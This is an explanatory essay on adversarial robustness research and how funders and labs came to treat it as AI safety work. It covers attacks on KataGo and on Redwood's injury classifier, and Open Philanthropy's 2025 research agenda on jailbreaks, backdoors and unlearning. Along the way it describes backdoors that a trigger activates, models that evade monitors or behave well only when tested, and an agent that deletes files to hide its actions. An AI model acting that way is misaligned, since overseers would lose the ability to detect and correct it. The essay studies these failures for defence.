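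- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** A newly trained adversary, using under 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%. A costlier adversary still won 42% at 65,536 positions.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind language models. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games.

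The defences made successful attacks require more resources, and blocking any one fixed attack was easy, but generalising from one attack to the next was difficult. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, explained that ring positions vary enormously but rarely occur when the program plays itself. The program therefore has too few examples to learn from, and each adversary exploits one of the many remaining gaps.

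Results from Go show that superhuman skill in a narrow domain does not guarantee robustness. They don't establish whether the same will hold for more general systems, and FAR.AI concedes that capability often does help. Results for newer language models are mixed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Part of Fable 5's advantage came from declining to answer. It answered 56.1% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1, and adjusting for this considerably narrowed the gap under the strongest attack.

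### Searching for rare, catastrophic failures

Ordinary tests may miss the rare inputs that make a model do something disastrous, and adversarial training is one possible remedy. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried this with a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was physically harmed.

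They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, a language model paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

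After all three rounds, contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The team could also set the classifier to block anything to which it assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. That rejected roughly a quarter of harmless excerpts, but people rated the remaining story continuations about as highly as unfiltered ones.

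Doubling the attacker's time does not come close to ruling out failure. On ordinary story excerpts, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said the work "fell well short" of its target and that the original announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, a researcher had found a passage containing "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" that the classifier rated only 0.10% likely to be injurious. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline cases, so the classifier had seen few blatant ones. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make it look more robust than it was.

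The same problem would be more serious in a misaligned model. Training it on the failures that testers find might remove its bad behaviour, or might only teach it to behave well on inputs that look like tests. Finding a failure proves that it exists, but finding none after such training is much weaker evidence that none remain.

The 2022 experiment also provides little evidence about whether adversarial training can remove misaligned behaviour. The injury classifier was small and often failed because it did not understand the story. Redwood Research calls this a capability failure: a model doing its best could make the same mistake, and a larger model would make fewer, without anyone learning much about alignment. KataGo's losses are similar, since it was trained to win. The catastrophes that most worry Redwood require skill, such as an AI breaking into the data centre that runs it and feeding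 its operators false data. A model capable of these actions can avoid the catastrophes by simply not taking them. Redwood saw this as grounds for optimism and proposed using tasks in which only a competent model could cause the bad outcome.

### Do tiny changes to images matter?

Much of the field's work concerns images altered within a small bound, which seems remote from the risks that AI safety is about. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that this work was remote even from practical security. Over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker had to make an undetectable change. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock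 it down. An attacker can also change nothing and wait for the classifier to make an ordinary mistake, so a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images can make a system less secure.

They also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence on that benchmark, without keeping to the limit on pixel changes it was trained to withstand. Accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background around each digit. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, typically within six tries.

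Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this. He argued that attackers look for errors that are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, rather than waiting for random mistakes, and that small perturbations supply such errors. How much accuracy on clean inputs to give up for robustness should depend on how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, one robust model was worth using only if the specified attack made up at least 7.1% of cases.

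Another reply is that an attack can expose an unsolved research problem without being a real-world threat. An imperceptible change that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole may be no use to any criminal, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a network will behave sensibly on every input close to those it handles well. Carlini takes this view in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, where he calls the guacamole attack "not a real threat" but a sign of something fundamental about machine-learning models. In *2021 attacks that matter*, Carlini (2021) also urged researchers to attack real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, under realistic conditions.

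The reply justifies studying small perturbations, but it doesn't show that defences against them will be useful elsewhere. Goodfellow and his colleagues had intended the bounded problem as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to others. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the bounded measure and did not seem to carry over. This matters for AI safety because a model trained against a judge can produce any text, such as a lone "{", and not just slightly altered correct answers. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism therefore doesn't undermine the argument about judges, but it weakens the case that image defences will help to build better judges.

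### Is robustness the best place to work?

Someone who accepts that exploitable helpers are dangerous may still doubt that more robustness research is the answer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* itself describes the area as fairly crowded but with only modest progress. FAR.AI advises researchers to be selective and favours neglected problems, such as unrestricted attacks on language models and training aimed only at preventing catastrophic outcomes. It also warns against treating "safety" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing.

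FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components. Developers could keep the main system from querying the tools that audit it, so it can't learn their weaknesses by trial and error. They could start from a model that imitates people and apply only limited reinforcement learning. Or they could periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the current judge. An exploit could then work on the judge the first time, as long as it didn't work repeatedly.

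Some people argue that surrounding safeguards can make up for a fragile model. This is plausible where the system can contain an error. A self-driving car must cope with missing stop signs anyway, so its designers can't rely on perfect sign recognition. FAR.AI gives an example in which misleading stickers make a car circle the block but never crash. The argument is weaker when the safeguards are also machine-learning models. Several independent checks are harder to get past than one, but adversarial examples often transfer between models, and a capable main system could combine exploits aimed at different checks in a single output.

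## How did funders, laboratories and researchers come to treat the field as safety work?

In 2016 the best-known research agenda for AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), left attackers mostly outside its scope. It focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its five problems were harmful side effects, reward hacking, oversight of work that is impractical to check every time, safe exploration, and inputs unlike the training data. It listed malicious attacks on models as a separate concern, alongside privacy and fairness. Adversarial examples were relevant to the agenda mainly because a learned reward function might contain the same kind of error, which an agent could come to exploit.

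*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made robustness one of four areas of ML safety, alongside monitoring, alignment and the wider systems around a model. Robustness covered both rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks, and the paper called for research on attacks to move beyond small changes to images. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman helped write both this agenda and the earlier *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

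### Grants for robustness

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, began paying for this research as safety work at about the same time. It usually described the grants as supporting adversarial robustness research "as a means to improve AI safety", and filed them under potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money, dates Cihang Xie's first award to January 2021 in *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. Its *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Robin Jia's award, which also covered how models handle unfamiliar data, to August 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, a third-party copy of the funder's data, lists Shibani Santurkar's grant in the same month. The twelve grants in the table total about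 $5.2 million.

| Researcher | Institution | Amount | Grant investigators, where named | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Olsson, Dewey | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Olsson, Beckstead | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Olsson | Open Philanthropy |
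| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Olsson | Longterm Wiki |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Olsson, Dewey | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Olsson, Dewey | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | | Good Ventures |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Olsson, Dewey | Open Philanthropy |
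| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Olsson, Beckstead | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | | Open Philanthropy |

Catherine Olsson investigated at least eight of the twelve grants, alone or with a colleague. She had worked on adversarial examples with Carlini and Goodfellow, and had argued in 2019 that such examples deserve study as an unsolved research problem even where no real attacker would use them. Several recipients were already prominent in the field, and the grants paid for more of the kind of research they were already doing. Wagner had broken defences with Carlini, and Tsipras and Santurkar had worked on the theorem on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

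Other funders had been paying for similar research as security work. An MIT project on adversarially robust learning ran from 2018 to 2021 under SaTC, a US federal cybersecurity programme, and its record cites concern about "malicious tampering" (CPS-VO, *SaTC*). The US military research agency DARPA awarded $3.1 million to a team led by Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland for defences against deception attacks (Herd, 2020, *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*). Whether a robustness project counted as safety work therefore often depended on why the funder was paying for it.

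Open Philanthropy also made a broader grant of $1,111,000 so that Steinhardt could fund students at UC Berkeley, and it listed robustness and value learning among the students' topics. It also reimbursed Steinhardt and three others $2,351 in technology costs for a study of attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen. It expected this to speed up progress on worst-case robustness.

Several other grants for this research lacked the stock phrase but still counted as spending on risks from advanced AI. Chaowei Xiao received $200,000 in August 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, and Xie received a further $114,000 in January 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $343,235 to Raghunathan, by then at Carnegie Mellon, to study adversarial examples, and $170,000 to Xiangyu Zhang at Purdue to make language models withstand attacks.

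### The 2025 request for proposals

In 2025 Open Philanthropy stopped supporting robustness research in general and asked for particular kinds of it. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced about $40 million for technical AI safety over five months, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas in five clusters. The first was "Adversarial machine learning", and the others covered sophisticated misbehaviour, the inner workings of models, theoretical grounds for trust, and alternative approaches. Eight areas were starred as favourites, four of them in the adversarial cluster.

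The main worry behind the request was misalignment. Open Philanthropy feared that an AI system might accidentally acquire goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, and might then be in a strong position to pursue them. In the adversarial cluster, a "blue team" tries to make a system follow a safety rule with very high reliability, and a "red team" looks for cases where the system breaks the rule. The method comes from security, but Open Philanthropy wanted to use it to learn how well developers can control what their own models do.

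The cluster had five areas: jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, control evaluations, backdoors, alternatives to adversarial training, and robust unlearning. All except robust unlearning were starred.

**Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment.** In its detailed guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy asked for inputs that produce "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developers tried to forbid. For example, an agent commits a competent violation if it deletes files to hide what it has done and finds another way when the first is blocked, but it has only made a mistake if it deletes them because it misread an instruction. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there is no clear line between the two, but it looked for actions that serve some goal over several steps or across variations of the situation.

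Open Philanthropy expected ordinary mistakes to become rarer as models improve, whereas a more capable model that pursues a forbidden goal will pursue it better. Redwood Research had drawn the same distinction after its work on an injury classifier. Requiring a model to pursue a forbidden goal competently is also a higher standard than most jailbreak tests use, since they only check whether the model answers instead of refusing.

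The guide departs further from the field's habits by preferring failures that nobody provoked. In the usual threat model, an attacker searches for the bad input. Open Philanthropy was more interested in inputs that might turn up by accident while an agent does its job, and it described this as a preference for safety over security. One suggested project would search the records of real agents at work for such inputs, leaving out anyone who was trying to cause trouble. Another would define a "natural" input more exactly, perhaps by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A nonsense string that an algorithm has tuned into a jailbreak has very high perplexity, so hardly anyone would type it by chance.

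The guide also favoured rules that developers train into a model over rules stated in the prompt. This gave low priority to much of the research on prompt injection, one of the main practical dangers for agents. The choice makes sense for a funder that wants to know whether developers can instil rules at all, but someone defending a company's email assistant would give prompt injection higher priority.

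A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Open Philanthropy compared experiments on backdoored models to medical challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. If safety training cannot remove a fault that researchers planted, it might also miss one that arose by itself.

Applicants had to assume an attacker with full control of the model's weights. A weaker attacker would be a poor stand-in for misalignment, which training could produce anywhere in the model. The guide preferred triggers that depend on meaning, such as a change in the kind of situation the model is in, over a fixed phrase. For defences, it favoured detecting the trigger while the model runs, on the grounds that finding or removing a backdoor in the weights was too difficult for now. It also invited attempts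 to replicate a finding by Hubinger and colleagues that adversarial training failed to remove backdoors and sometimes made them worse. One weakness of the comparison with a challenge trial is that a deliberately planted fault may be easier or harder to remove than a naturally occurring one.

Unlearning tries to delete knowledge from a model, such as the virology that could help someone build a biological weapon. A model that declines to discuss virology still contains the knowledge, so the guide proposed a stricter test for robust unlearning. A red team gets the model's weights and some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tries to recover others by any method. If it succeeds, the knowledge was still in the weights. Existing methods failed this test badly. For this test, Open Philanthropy kept the field's traditional white-box attacker, because the danger includes theft of the model.

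### From perturbed inputs to perturbed activations

The remaining area was alternatives to adversarial training, which generalizes poorly to new attacks and weakens a language model's general abilities. Open Philanthropy wanted methods that improve a single model's worst-case behaviour. It excluded filters and monitors placed around the model, on the grounds that these also have defects and that an attacker, or the model itself, might learn to evade them.

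One of its suggestions, latent adversarial training, descends directly from the method of Mądry and colleagues. The early layers of a language model turn a prompt x into hidden activations h(x), a list of intermediate numbers, and the later layers g turn these into a reply. Ordinary adversarial training changes x. The latent version leaves the prompt alone and adds the perturbation δ to the activations:

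min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights used by both h and g, y is the reply the developer wants, and ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. Training then works much as it does for images, with PGD-like steps to find δ for each prompt.

This allows tiny changes, which are possible with activations but not with words. The developer also doesn't need to find the input that triggers the bad behaviour. Suppose a backdoored model sabotages code only when the prompt contains a certain password. A search through activations only has to reach a state similar to the one the password produces, whereas a search through prompts would have to find the password itself.

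Choosing ε is difficult. If the bound is tight, the search may miss the dangerous state, since a rare and extreme behaviour could come from activations far from any seen in training. If it is loose, the search finds states that no prompt could produce, and the model trains against failures that cannot happen. Like the ℓ∞ bound on images, this bound is a rough approximation, in this case of the activations that real text could cause. The guide suggested letting δ move further in directions where real activations vary more, and limiting how many of the model's internal features δ may change.

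Open Philanthropy also gave $45,000 for a project on latent adversarial training led by Stephen Casper. The guide named two other promising methods. The first, by Zou and colleagues, trains a model on a set of harmful behaviours without searching for the prompts that cause them. The second trains a model to reason through its developer's rules before it replies.

### The grants that followed

Some of the grants that followed match the request closely. Huan Sun at Ohio State University received two, one to study computer-using agents that depart from the user's intentions even when the input is harmless, according to the university's data institute, TDAI (2025). The other concerns the reasoning limits of transformers. Redwood Research received $1.1 million for joint projects with outside researchers related to the request, according to Good Ventures.

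Other grants fit its topics, though the money may not have come through it. OptimAI Lab (2025) announced a two-year award for work on unlearning in language models. Anudeep Das and two fellow students at the University of Waterloo won $58,100 to build backdoors that a model's own earlier output can trigger, according to Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Anudeep Das and collaborators awarded $58,100 USD from Open Philanthropy* (2025). They assume the attacker has access to the weights, as the guide required, and want to show that removing a backdoor can damage the model even when the removal succeeds. University of Maryland's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior* describes a $1 million project, led by Furong Huang, on models that appear safe but don't reliably follow their rules.

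The request was part of a much larger expansion. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the technical safety team, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team's grants would rise from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The final total was more than $150 million, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Mendel spent most of his time soliciting better proposals. He wrote requests, pitched safety topics to promising researchers and steered applicants towards more ambitious plans, which is one way a funder can lead security researchers to be classed as safety researchers.

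The sums have grown again since the change of name. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. The announcement does not mention adversarial robustness, but it names only a few large grants. The funder has also given $1 million to Maksym Andriushchenko, whose work on jailbreaking agents is cited in the 2025 guide. ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* describes his subject as the safety and alignment of autonomous agents.

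### Researchers' jobs and stated views

Meanwhile, AI companies were hiring the field's leading researchers, sometimes for explicit safety posts. Mądry took leave from MIT and in 2023 became head of OpenAI's new Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI moved him to other research in 2024. Kolter kept his post at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release. Goodfellow had joined DeepMind in 2022. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, and Javier Rando joined Anthropic the same year. Milad Nasr was at OpenAI by October 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared.

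Florian Tramèr stayed in academia, at ETH Zurich. The research organisation FAR.AI supports him from a $12 million fund that Open Philanthropy provided, and FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* calls his project "Failure Modes in Superhuman Systems". The project covers three standard security topics, data poisoning, model stealing and prompt injection, as well as checks on whether a model's answers are consistent.

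Some of these people have stated their views on AI risk, which the facts above don't show. Goodfellow and Song both signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Carlini wrote on his website that he was moving to Anthropic to continue his work on adversarial machine learning, and that people there shared his safety concerns. A researcher can have such concerns without believing that current robustness work is succeeding. Carlini was also a co-author, with Rando and Tramèr, of the 2025 paper expressing doubt that the field was making progress on language models.

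### "Safety" and "security"

The terms "security" and "safety" overlap so much that some people would merge them. Open Philanthropy's guide separates them by intent, so that security is about whether an adversary can make a model break its developer's rules, while safety is about which violations arise when nobody wants them.

Failures under attack and failures in ordinary use call for different evidence and different remedies. A jailbreak that took an expert many hours shows that a determined attacker can succeed, but it gives no estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Likewise, a year of ordinary use without incident would not show how well the model resists attack. A company can ban an attacker's account or limit the number of attempts, but there is no one to ban when a model fails unprovoked. If developers reported both kinds of result as "safety", progress on one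 could hide a lack of progress on the other.

But the same experiment can often serve both purposes. A backdoored model can represent either sabotage by an outsider or a goal that arose in training. Open Philanthropy also put jailbreaks and unprovoked misbehaviour in a single research area, because both show how well developers can instil rules. It has also funded work explicitly labelled as security. Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research* records a grant for a catalogue of known attacks, which the funder's AI-risk team hoped would advance the security field. The two kinds of work can share methods and funding and still go by separate names, provided that each study states whether its failures needed an attacker.
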